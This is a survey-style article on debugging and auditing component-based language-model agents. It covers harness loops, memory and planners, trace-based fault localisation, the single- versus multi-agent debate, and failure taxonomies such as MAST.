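# Debugging and auditing language-model agents built from separate components

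## What are the parts of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model (a program that continues a given text) repeatedly chooses actions to carry out a task. The actions are mostly tool calls, such as running a command, searching the web or editing a file. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software. Some agents consist of little more than a model and a loop of ordinary code. Others divide the work among components, such as a planner or a memory, each with its own inputs, outputs and function.

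A developer debugs an agent by finding the cause of a failure and repairing it. Someone else, such as a customer or regulator, may audit the agent to establish what it did and whether it had permission. Both jobs start from a record of what each part received and returned, so developers and auditors need to know where one part ends and the next begins.

### One pass of the loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a function from a context to an output. The context is the complete input to one call, a single sequence containing instructions, tool descriptions, history and earlier results. The output is text, so the model cannot open a file itself. It can only produce text that names a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, and another program has to act on that text. That program is the harness, the ordinary code around the model that assembles its inputs and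 carries out its tool calls.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness handles a small request, in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model a context containing standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the printed file to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The model may then return another tool call, and the cycle repeats until a response contains a message for the user and no tool call. A model call is one request to the model together with its response, and a single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

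Write $c_t$ for the context of model call $t$, $y_t$ for the model's output and $r_t$ for the tool's result. The harness then computes

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus y_t \oplus r_t$$

where $\oplus$ means appending. Codex sends every request complete, without relying on the server to remember the previous one, so whatever the model has to go on about the run so far must be in $c_t$. The context also keeps growing, and every model has a maximum, its context window. When the context passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it. From then on the equation no longer describes the run. One of the replacement items is encrypted, so a person who inspects the context cannot read everything that the model works from.

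People use the word "harness" loosely for a whole product, the scaffold that runs a benchmark, or a programming framework. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a system must meet while it runs: a loop, a tool interface, management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The last condition is contentious. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the harness executes, stores, routes and logs, and does not interfere with the model's reasoning. The choice of definition matters in practice because an agent without a checking step has no checks in its record.

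### What each component receives and returns

| Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The task and the results so far | The choice of which component acts next, and that component's input |
| Planner | A task, usually with constraints and the available tools | Ordered subtasks |
| Memory | A record to store, or a query | A receipt for the stored record, or stored items that go into a later context |
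| Tool | Arguments in a fixed format | A result or an error |
| Verifier | A proposed action or answer, and the rules that apply to it | Acceptance or rejection, preferably with a reason |

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives an example with most of these parts. An agent monitors the batteries in a fleet of electric service vehicles, and one vehicle reports overheating. A goal manager turns the alert into a diagnosis task. The planner, often a generative model, suggests that recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching detailed thermal maps, running a simulation and, if the risk is too high, limiting the vehicle's power and asking the operator to plan a service stop. A verifier checks the hypothesis against known failure modes and the proposed actions against policy. A tool router turns each action into a call with exact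 arguments, and an execution gateway validates the arguments and runs the simulation in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the real vehicle. A safety supervisor then either authorises the power limit or stops and calls in a human.

In that design, the goal manager, the router and the supervisor share the work of an orchestrator, though no component has that name. Names vary this much throughout the literature, so what a component receives and returns is a better guide to its function than its name. Some orchestrators are plain code with fixed routing rules, so the same inputs always lead to the same next component. Others call a model to choose the next component.

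Tools have the simplest interface. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness passes a name and an input and gets back a string. It has no information about whether a container, a phone or a game emulator produced that string.

Memory holds records that one step writes and that the harness may place in the model's context much later, even in a different run. Nowaczyk separates working memory (scratch notes for the current case), episodic memory (accounts of earlier cases) and semantic memory (documents and facts). Nowaczyk also recommends that a memory read return each item with its ranking score and an identifier for the retrieval policy. The model receives only the items that the retrieval code selected, with no indication of what the code left out.

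### Three ways to arrange the model calls

The simplest design is one model in one loop, as in Codex. The model reads the README and decides what to do next in the same call, so planning is not a separate step. Codex does give the model a tool for updating its plan, so the record may contain a plan as the arguments of a tool call. The loop Bolin describes has no separate step that compares later actions with that plan.

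A developer can also call one model in several roles. The harness sends planning instructions in one call and reviewing instructions in another, with different tools for each. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) represents a role as a triple $(b, p, \tau)$ of base model, prompt and tool set. If all roles share the same $b$, they differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. They may also share one running history, to which the harness appends the next role's instructions.

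In the most divided design, several agents run separate loops with separate contexts. The most common layout, according to *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), has an orchestrator that splits the task, assigns subtasks to specialised workers and combines their results. If the contexts are fully separate, the orchestrator and each worker share only what they send each other. Papers on these systems also call each worker an agent, so "agent" can mean the whole system or one component of it.

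Separate boxes in a diagram of an agent may all represent the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* points out that most multi-agent systems use one base model for every role. The paper also proves that, in such a system, a single conversation that switches prompts at each step can produce the same distribution of transcripts as separate instances of the model would. The proof assumes that tools behave deterministically, that routing depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the model's sampling is either deterministic or draws on shared randomness. It works by induction over the steps, because both versions give the model the same prompt and history at each step.

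The result covers only roles that work from a common history, so it doesn't apply to a worker whose context leaves out part of that history. In the paper's experiments, mainly on GPT-4o-mini (a small and now old model), the single conversation performed about as well as the divided workflows on coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. Whether dividing an agent improves its results is still in dispute. For debugging, it is enough to know that a planner and a verifier can make the same mistake because the same model produced both outputs, even if they are in different files, with different permissions and separate log entries.

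### From modular programs to reference architectures

Long before language models existed, programmers divided systems into parts, hoping to make faults easier to find. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) quotes a 1970 textbook that promised developers could trace errors to specific modules, but objects that nobody explained where to divide a system. The paper's example is a program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end) and lists the rotations alphabetically. If the program is divided by processing step into input, rotation, sorting and output, every module depends on how the lines are stored, so changing the storage format means changing all of them. The same change affects only one module if each module is instead given a single design decision to hide from the others.

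Parnas therefore defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", and noted that the two versions might be identical once assembled into a running program. Similarly, when all of an agent's roles use one model, the roles are separated by their prompts, permissions and records but run on the same weights.

The idea was applied to language models for practical reasons. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) wanted to compensate for models' lack of current information and inability to do arithmetic. Their design, from the company AI21 Labs, used a router to send each input to an expert module, either another language model or a conventional program such as a calculator. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit additions right. The AI21 router, trained only on one-digit additions, passed the correct numbers to its calculator for additions of up to nine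 digits. Because the calculator did the arithmetic, any wrong answer had to come from the router passing it the wrong operation or numbers.

A year later, *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) separated planning from tool use to reduce cost. The dominant pattern, ReAct, alternates written reasoning with tool calls in a single loop, much as Codex does now. In a run of $k$ reasoning steps, the harness sends the text of step $j$ to the model again in each of the $k-j$ steps that follow, so total input grows roughly with the square of $k$. In ReWOO, a Planner writes all the steps in advance, with numbered placeholders for the results. Workers call the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a Solver composes the answer from the plan and the evidence. Averaged over six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text)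 than ReAct and scored 4.4 percentage points higher. These figures come from an old generation of models, and the design has an obvious drawback, since the Planner commits to its steps before seeing any results. But it also produces a complete, separate plan that a person or a program can check before any tool runs.

Current reference architectures divide an agent into components. Alenezi's separates the model from control flow, memory and tool execution, and applies permission checks and tracing to all of them. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes an agent as a tuple of model, memory, tools, verifiers and environment. On each pass of its loop, the agent observes, retrieves from memory, proposes an action, validates it, executes it and updates the memory. Xu also reports that systems increasingly let a planner propose actions and a separate executor carry them out under tighter permissions.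 These are recommended designs, and Alenezi drew partly on vendors' descriptions of their own platforms, which give little idea of how many deployed agents are built this way. Anthropic's hosted service is one built example. It splits an agent into a session (the log of events), a harness and a sandbox, and its engineers can replace any of them without disturbing the others.

### Records, and two uses for them

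A step is one action by one component within a run, such as a model call, a memory read or a tool execution. A log is the stored sequence of entries about these steps. A trace links the steps of a single run, showing what each step received and returned and which steps led to others. Usage is loose here too. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), for example, uses "trace" and "log" interchangeably for the record of all messages, tool calls and results in a run.

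In a short run of a single loop, the trace and the context hold nearly the same text, so they are easy to confuse. They differ once the harness compacts the history, because the context then holds a summary and the original messages are lost unless something stored them elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic keeps a durable session log outside the context window, and the harness chooses which events to pass to the model.

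Developers and auditors use these records to answer different questions. Suppose the vehicle agent limited a van's power and the battery turned out to be healthy. A developer wants to know why, for example whether the telemetry tool returned an old reading or the planner ignored a good one. The developer needs prompts, tool calls, responses and errors to find out, and can then change a prompt and rerun the case. An auditor wants to know who or what authorised the power limit, whether policy allowed it, and whether the required simulation ran first. Alenezi's specification for an audit log reflects these concerns by linking each action to the principal that initiated it (a person, a service account or an agent role with its own identity), the agent that acted, the model and prompt version, the time and the outcome.

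Nowaczyk expects the same structured traces to serve both root-cause analysis and regulatory evidence. A well-designed record could do that, but a debugging trace can omit who was entitled to approve the command, even if it reproduces every word the planner received. An audit log can likewise show that a valid approval came at the right time but omit the stale reading that made the approval a mistake.

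## Why does separating the parts make failures easier to locate?

An ordinary program often stops and raises an error where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe output. The investigator then has little to start from except that output. Recording the boundaries between components lets the investigator judge each component separately.

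### Judging a component by its own input

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain the principle in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* with a program that prepares tax returns. One module computes adjusted gross income (roughly, the income that counts for tax). Another computes deductions, some of which depend on income, and a third writes the return. If the deductions on a finished return are wrong, the fault may be in the deductions module, or that module may have applied the right rules to a wrong figure from the income module. A developer can tell which by checking the income figure that passed between the two modules, provided the program kept it.

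Suppose component $i$ receives $x_i$ and returns $y_i$, and let $S_i(x_i, y_i)$ be true when $y_i$ is a correct output for $x_i$. The developer blames component $i$ only if $S_i(x_i, y_i)$ is false. An error in an earlier component changes $x_i$ but doesn't make $S_i$ false, so the developer doesn't blame component $i$ for an error it only received.

The developer also needs some assurance that the search will find a culprit. The tax program provides it because its specifications fit together. If every module is right for its input, the whole return is right:

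$$S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \Rightarrow S_{\text{whole}}$$

A wrong return therefore means at least one $S_i$ is false. Kästner and colleagues add that repairing a module in such a system never makes the whole less correct, though it may expose another bug that the repaired one hid. They present this as an ideal. Components that learn from examples often have no specification to check against, which is the difficulty with the image-captioning system they discuss.

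Programmers have used this kind of question for decades in algorithmic debugging. The debugger asks the programmer whether a part of the program returned the right result for its input, and uses the answer to choose the next question. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, give the example of a program that should sort a list but turns [1,3] into [3,1]. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest and inserts the number into the sorted result. The programmer answers that sorting [3] to get [3] is right, inserting 1 into [3] to get [3,1] is wrong, and inserting 1 into an empty list to get [1] is right. The insertion function returned a wrong result even though everything it relied on was right, so the programmer can tell without reading the code that the bug must be in that function. Its comparison of two numbers is the wrong way round.

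### An invented example: the 170-euro hotel

Suppose a company has an agent that books hotels for its staff, and the travel policy allows 150 euros a night. The agent books a room for 170. The employee sees only the confirmation, and a fault in any of four components would explain it. The record of the run contains more:

| Component | Fault that would explain the booking | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
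| Memory | It returned an outdated limit | Query for the hotel limit; result 180 euros |
| Orchestrator | It left the limit out of the planner's input | Task and 180-euro limit passed to the planner |
| Planner | It ignored the limit | Room at 170 euros chosen, with a limit of 180 |
| Search tool | It listed the room below its real price | Room listed at 170 euros, the price the hotel charged |

The developer opens the policy and finds a limit of 150, but memory returned 180, so memory is at fault. The other entries show that the remaining components worked correctly: the orchestrator passed on the 180, the planner stayed below it, and the search tool returned the true price.

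The developer had to look at the policy itself for this. The steps in the run are all consistent with each other, so checking the record for contradictions won't turn up any. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures through the dependencies between steps, argues more generally that signals taken only from the run can mislead, because they may rest on the assumptions that led the agent to fail. The method therefore starts its search from a separate expectation of how the agent should have behaved on that task.

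Even when the record traces an error to memory, it can't show whether memory failed unless the developer has decided what memory is supposed to do. Perhaps 180 was the real limit when someone stored it, and the company lowered it afterwards. The retrieval code then returned exactly what the store contained. If memory is supposed to return stored items faithfully, it worked correctly, and the fault lies in whatever should have updated the store. But memory failed if it is supposed to return the limit in force today.

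### Search by halving

A developer can check every boundary in the hotel run, but doing this for a long run takes a lot of work. If a 40-step run ends badly, finding the step where it went wrong could take 39 checks when the developer goes in order.

A developer can locate the error in a 40-step run with at most 6 checks by repeatedly halving the range of steps that could contain it. The developer first checks whether the state of the work after step 20 is still right for the task. If it is, the error came in steps 21 to 40; otherwise, it came in steps 1 to 20. The next check splits the remaining 20 steps, and so on. In general, a run of $n$ steps needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ checks.

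Each of these checks requires more than the one in the tax example. Knowing that step 20 was right for its own input doesn't tell the developer whether steps 1 to 19 produced the right input. To halve the search, the developer must judge whether everything the agent has produced so far is right for the task. When the search has narrowed to a single step, with a correct state before it and a wrong one after it, the developer knows that this step introduced the error.

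Insa and Silva measured how many questions halving saves when debugging conventional programs. They took the recorded executions of 28 programs, placed a simulated bug at every possible point in turn, and counted the questions needed to find it. Their best halving method asked roughly 13% of the possible questions on average, compared with 51% for checking one part after another. The saving grows with the size of the execution. In the largest, with 4,619 sub-computations, halving needed about a dozen questions and checking in order about 2,300. The simulated programmer always answered correctly, but someone judging an agent's half-finished work may not.

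In the same paper's method, the programmer can give each part a weight for how likely it is to contain the bug. The debugger then tries to halve the total weight rather than the number of parts. This would suit agents, which mix model calls with ordinary code. If a developer can rule out 30 of 40 steps because they run simple, well-tested code, finding the bug among the other 10 takes at most 4 checks.

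This search assumes that once an error is made, every later boundary looks wrong. That often isn't true of agents, because later steps repair or mask earlier errors. Suppose the agent misreads a date at step 8, corrects it at step 25 and books the wrong city at step 30. The date is still wrong after step 20, so the developer searches steps 1 to 20, finds the date error, which did no lasting harm, and never looks at step 30. Masking can lead the developer to rule out the step that caused the failure. If the agent stores a wrong price limit at step 8 but doesn't use it until step 30, the work may look fine after step 20, so the developer searches only the later steps.

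Some recent methods handle repaired errors directly by having a language model read the record and name the faulty step. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has the model decide, quoting evidence, whether the agent later repaired each candidate mistake and whether the mistake still led, link by link, to the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its model to choose the earlier step when a later one only repeats or spreads a mistake. These instructions require the model to consider the whole run, so the methods lose the efficiency of searching by halving.

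Halving also works less well when the answers are unreliable, because one wrong answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), language models that searched logs by halving identified the responsible component less often than models that received the whole log at once.

### Testing, replacing and restricting a part

A developer who suspects the planner in the hotel example can run it alone, without making a real booking. They give it the task, a list of rooms and a limit of 150 euros, and see whether it still picks the room at 170. A model's output can vary between calls, so they can repeat the test many times and count the failures. A developer can also resend a saved context in a single-loop agent, but that context contains the whole history of the run, so it is harder to tell which part influenced the choice.

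The developer can also replace the memory with a few lines of code that always return 150 and run the agent again. If the agent now books within the limit, the memory is more likely to be at fault. Nowaczyk recommends a related practice, connecting the agent to mock tools, simulators or read-only versions of real systems before deployment. Developers can also strengthen a verifier without changing the planner, which makes it easier to attribute a change in the agent's behaviour to the verifier.

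Limiting each part's permissions reduces the number of parts that could have caused a failure. If only the booking tool holds the credentials for paying hotels, no other component can have paid for the room directly. In Nowaczyk's battery-monitoring agent, some tools can only read telemetry and others can only run simulations. Tools that act on the vehicle accept only reversible commands within set limits. A router refuses calls that are badly formed or against policy, and its refusals help show whether the plan, the interface or the environment was at fault. Alenezi goes further and requires every action with an outside effect to pass through a policy gateway, so the model can never call the tools for these actions directly. An investigator can then look for all of these actions at the gateway. Both arguments are based on design, and neither Nowaczyk nor Alenezi measured how much time the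 restrictions save in practice.

### When a boundary is useful

Separating out part of an agent does little to help a developer locate failures unless that component has an interface narrow enough to inspect, a task that someone can check, and a record of everything that influenced it.

WordPress, the blogging software, provides an example of an interface that is too wide. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins that both transform the text of a post. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer finds the tag. Each plugin works alone, but they conflict because either may change any part of the post. WordPress reduces the problem by having plugins extend particular places on a page, such as the header links. Similarly,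 an agent's developer can pass the planner a task, a limit and a list of rooms in fixed fields. If the planner receives the entire conversation instead, its mistake may come from anywhere in it, and the developer has to read all of it to judge whether the plan was right for that input.

The duty must be something that a person or a program can check. "Propose no room above the limit in the input" can be checked definitively, while "Make a good plan" is too vague for that. The duty need not be formal, since, as Kästner and colleagues note, most specifications in practical software are informal or unwritten, and developers can often supply one when they need it.

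Research on fault-finding suggests that explicit checks of this kind help. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) introduces AgentScope, which condenses a long run into a more abstract structure, checks that structure against invariants (conditions that should always hold), and then selects the decisive error. AgentScope located failures substantially better than earlier methods on two benchmarks, one of which the same paper introduced. Another system, AgentRx, has a language model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy and tests every step against them. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, the model that makes the final judgement then has much less to work out than it would from the raw record. AgentRx writes its constraints specifically for diagnosis, but a designer who had given each component a clear duty from the start would already have some of them.

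Shared state that nobody records is harder to notice, because the log looks complete without it. *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from conventional software. The researchers built a train-ticket system from 41 microservices, which are small programs that run separately and call one another over a network, and reproduced 22 faults that engineers had met in industry. In one, some bookings failed because the reservation service behaved differently when an administrator was examining the tickets of a particular station. Developers compared the trace of a failed booking with that of a successful one and found no difference, because the same services had made the same calls. The difference appeared when they added the ticket service's state to the trace, including the region that the administrator was examining.

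Agents can share state through a common folder, a database or a cache. If two workers edit the same file and the log contains only the messages between them, the recorded input of each worker is incomplete. A developer who checks a worker's output against its recorded input may then blame it for a change the other worker made.

### Is it the splitting or the logging that helps?

Developers who divide an agent usually also start recording what passes between its parts, so they can easily credit the division with benefits that come from the record. In the hotel example, a single-loop agent that looked up the limit with a tool call would have the result, 180, in its log, and the same comparison with the policy would show that it was wrong. A separate planner adds a plan with its own recorded input, so the developer can judge the plan without reading the rest of the run.

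The microservice study separates these effects better than most because its system stayed divided in the same way throughout. Six graduate students debugged the 22 faults. For each fault, one student had plain logs, another had searchable logs with charts, and a third also had traces that linked all the calls belonging to one user request. For the ten faults that arose from interactions between services, the times that Zhou and colleagues report average 5.8 hours with plain logs and 3.0 hours with linked traces, including the time taken to fix the fault. Several faults inside a single service were easy to find with plain logs. Only one student tried each combination of fault and method, so differences in skill could have affected any single result, but debugging was faster with linked traces for all ten interaction faults.

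The same researchers interviewed 16 engineers about the original faults. Finding and fixing a fault took 9.5 hours on average when it involved one service and 48 hours when it involved more than three. These figures make it difficult to argue that dividing a system into services speeds up debugging on its own. They don't prove that division slowed anyone down, because faults that spread over many services may just be harder.

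The closest experiment that varied the division itself predates today's agents. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) had 20 people at a software company use a language model to write a peer review or a set of travel flashcards. Each person did the task twice with the same model, once with a single text box and once with a chain of smaller steps, where each step's output became the next step's input. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the system at 6.2 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. Reruns with nothing changed made up 36% of their reruns and edits with the chain, compared with 51% with the text box.

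The recordings and interviews give some idea why. Participants used individual steps as small tests to trace a bad final result to its local cause. Some kept a good intermediate result fixed while they worked on the next step. One participant tried to reproduce the chain inside the single text box and became nervous about editing the long prompt, because any change might affect everything else. However, nine participants found the chain more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how a change in one step would affect the final result.

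Wu and colleagues didn't measure how quickly or how well people found faults. The chain displayed its intermediate results and the single prompt had none, so the experiment can't separate the effect of smaller steps from the effect of seeing the results passed between them. Unlike agents, the chains also didn't choose their own actions.

Comparisons of divided and undivided agents mostly measure whether the agent completes its task. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tested three ways of running a small factory. A single agent and a group of agents that communicated as equals each solved 93% of the challenges, and a group under an orchestrator solved 87%. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces and analyses research software for modelling cells. When the researchers merged its planner and executor, its success rate fell from 88.9% to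 65.4%. Separating the parts improved the success rate only in the second study, and even when an agent succeeds more often, its remaining failures can become harder to explain.

The factory study includes some fault-finding, but the agents were looking for faults in the factory. When a conveyor-belt fault produced no error message, the single agent solved it in only 40% of its attempts, because its context grew until it could no longer identify the cause within its tool-call limit. Among the divided agents, a diagnosis could lose detail as it passed between them. Neither result shows how easily a person could have found a fault in the agents themselves.

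*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It injects ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems and matches the faulty runs with fault-free ones, producing a benchmark of 275 traces with known causes. However, it has no undivided version of each system for comparison. No published experiment seems to put the same faults in a divided and an undivided agent, keep equally complete logs of both, and measure how often people or programs find the cause. For now, the evidence that good records speed up debugging is stronger than the evidence that splitting an agent does.

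## When does separation cause failures of its own?

Dividing an agent into components gives developers boundaries to inspect, but each component must then pass the next one the information it needs. If the orchestrator omits a detail, a worker has to fill it in and may do so incorrectly, even though the log of the whole run contains it. Developers disagree about how much damage these omissions cause and whether the benefits of dividing an agent outweigh that damage.

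### The case for a single thread

A well-known argument against splitting comes from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes (the areas that count as collisions), and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first worker produces a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

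The background worker did little wrong given its input. Super Mario Bros. also has green pipes, and Flappy Bird does not appear in Yan's wording of the subtask. The orchestrator left out the one detail that would have made clear which game was meant.

Copying the original task into every worker's context would prevent this mistake. Yan thinks it isn't enough in a real product, where the agent has usually exchanged several messages with the user and made some tool calls before it divides the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means, so workers should receive full traces. Even that fails if the workers run in parallel, because neither sees what the other is doing. The bird and the background may still clash in visual style, since each worker had to pick a style and nobody had chosen one beforehand.

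Yan's default is a single-threaded agent, in which every model call follows from one continuous history. Yan's argument is about reliability, but a single history also makes the log easier to follow, because decisions appear in the order the agent made them and the reader doesn't have to work out which worker knew what at the time.

The essay gives an example from practice but no measurements. In 2024, many coding agents, including Devin, had a large model describe a code change in prose and a small model rewrite the file to match. Slight ambiguities in the description often led the small model to make the wrong edit. By 2025, agents more often had a single model decide on the edit and make it in one action.

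A single thread doesn't avoid handovers altogether. For tasks that outgrow the context window, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected that this is already a multi-agent system. The dispute is partly about terminology, but the compressor does determine what history reaches the main model, and Yan admits that the compression is hard to get right.

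### The case for separate contexts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), published the day after Yan's essay, describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and starts several workers. Each worker searches in its own context window and sends back condensed findings. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with workers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split up the list and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

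In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, because separate context windows let the system use more tokens on one question than a single window allows. But the extra tokens may also account for some of the 90.2% gain, and Anthropic gives no result for a single agent with the same token budget.

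There are other reasons to split an agent into separate workers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that as tasks grow, the skills they need become hard to fit into one agent without conflicts in its prompt, context and objectives. Separate workers can also have separate tools and permissions. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes an agent for particle-physics simulations in which one worker reads PDF files, another runs scripts and another draws plots. Each worker sees only the orchestrator's instructions and its own tool calls and replies.

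A narrow handover of this kind can work well. In one run, MadAgents had to install a physics program called MadGraph. The worker that installed it reported that the program failed to start only because the Python module "six" was missing. A different worker then installed the module, and the program started. The second worker didn't need the installation history because the report contained the exact fault.

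Anthropic's early handovers were much vaguer. The lead agent sent instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", which left one worker looking into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The engineers then had the lead agent give every worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. They also recommend that workers save large results to files and pass back a reference, so that the lead agent doesn't have to retell them. Both camps compare the loss of information to the game of telephone. Anthropic does so in this advice, and jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, does so to explain why splitting a task loses critical information.

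The system was hard to debug even though it was divided into separate agents. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or failing tools until they added full tracing in production. Small changes to the lead agent could also change the workers' behaviour unpredictably, so testing a worker by itself would have missed some problems.

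Anthropic and Yan disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for its design, because they have fewer parts that can be done in parallel and models were not yet good at coordinating with other agents in real time.

### MAST: counting failures in finished traces

Both companies were describing their own products. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked for failures in seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev, whose agents play the roles in a software company. The tests used existing programming and mathematics problems. According to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, the frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time.

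Human experts read about 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces. Its labels agreed fairly well with the experts', with a kappa of 0.77 according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, which hosts 1,242 of the labelled traces.

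| Category | Share of labelled failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
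| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

These shares come from the latest version of the paper, so figures cited elsewhere may differ. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, quotes an earlier version that put inter-agent misalignment at 36.94%.

The 32.3% is a poor estimate of the share of failures that handovers cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) breaks the category down by mode. It presents the figures as rates in its own runs, though they appear to be MAST's. Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. The largest mode in the category, at 13.2%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can happen with only one agent. The most common mode overall, repeating steps (15.7%), also occurs in single agents. *Towards Risk-free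 AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 120 single-agent runs that found the same loops.

The figures could also be too low, because a labeller can mark a trace "withheld information" only after noticing that one component had something another needed. In the Flappy Bird example, a labeller might record only that the worker departed from the task. Communication seems hard to judge even for experts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged whether agents working together had grounded their exchange in confirmed facts, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.398).

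MAST's labels come from reading finished traces, so they record what went wrong in a run but not whether it made the run fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the labels to its own agents and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but also in 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%.

The possible failures also depend on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems studied for MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, can't occur. But there are also failures that MAST doesn't include, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has the capability it needs.

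Cemri and colleagues also changed some of the systems and ran them again, which gives better evidence about causes. Clearer roles in ChatDev raised its success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of the result against the overall objective gave a gain of 15.6%. The underlying model stayed the same, so some of the failures came from how the system was organised. But both versions were still divided, and MAST has no matching single-agent runs, so the results don't show how many failures the division itself caused.

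### When the handover is a plan

In many divided agents, the planner gives the executor a written plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested how closely a model follows such a plan and what happens when the plan is poor. They used SWE-agent, a single-loop agent that repairs software, and wrote the plan into its prompt. The experiment had no separate planner, but an executor in a divided agent is in a similar position because nothing forces it to follow the plan it receives.

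The standard plan had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the plan. The current version of the paper covers 21,120 runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites it under an earlier title and gives the number of runs as about 10,000.

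They measured compliance from the recorded actions, without asking a language model to judge. Let $C$ be the share of planned phases that occur in the run. $O$ is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order relative to one another, divided by the number of planned phases. $F$ is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does things the plan doesn't mention. Overall compliance is their geometric mean:

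$$PC = (C \cdot O \cdot F)^{1/3}$$

Suppose a run first reproduces the bug at step 1, navigates at step 5, patches at step 8 and validates at step 10. The run contains all four phases and no others, so $C = F = 1$. Three of the four are in the right order relative to one another, so $O = 3/4$ and $PC \approx 0.91$.

All four models repaired fewer bugs without a plan. But leaving a phase out of the plan could hurt performance more than removing the plan altogether, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than none. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because that phase helped it find and correct faulty patches before submitting them.

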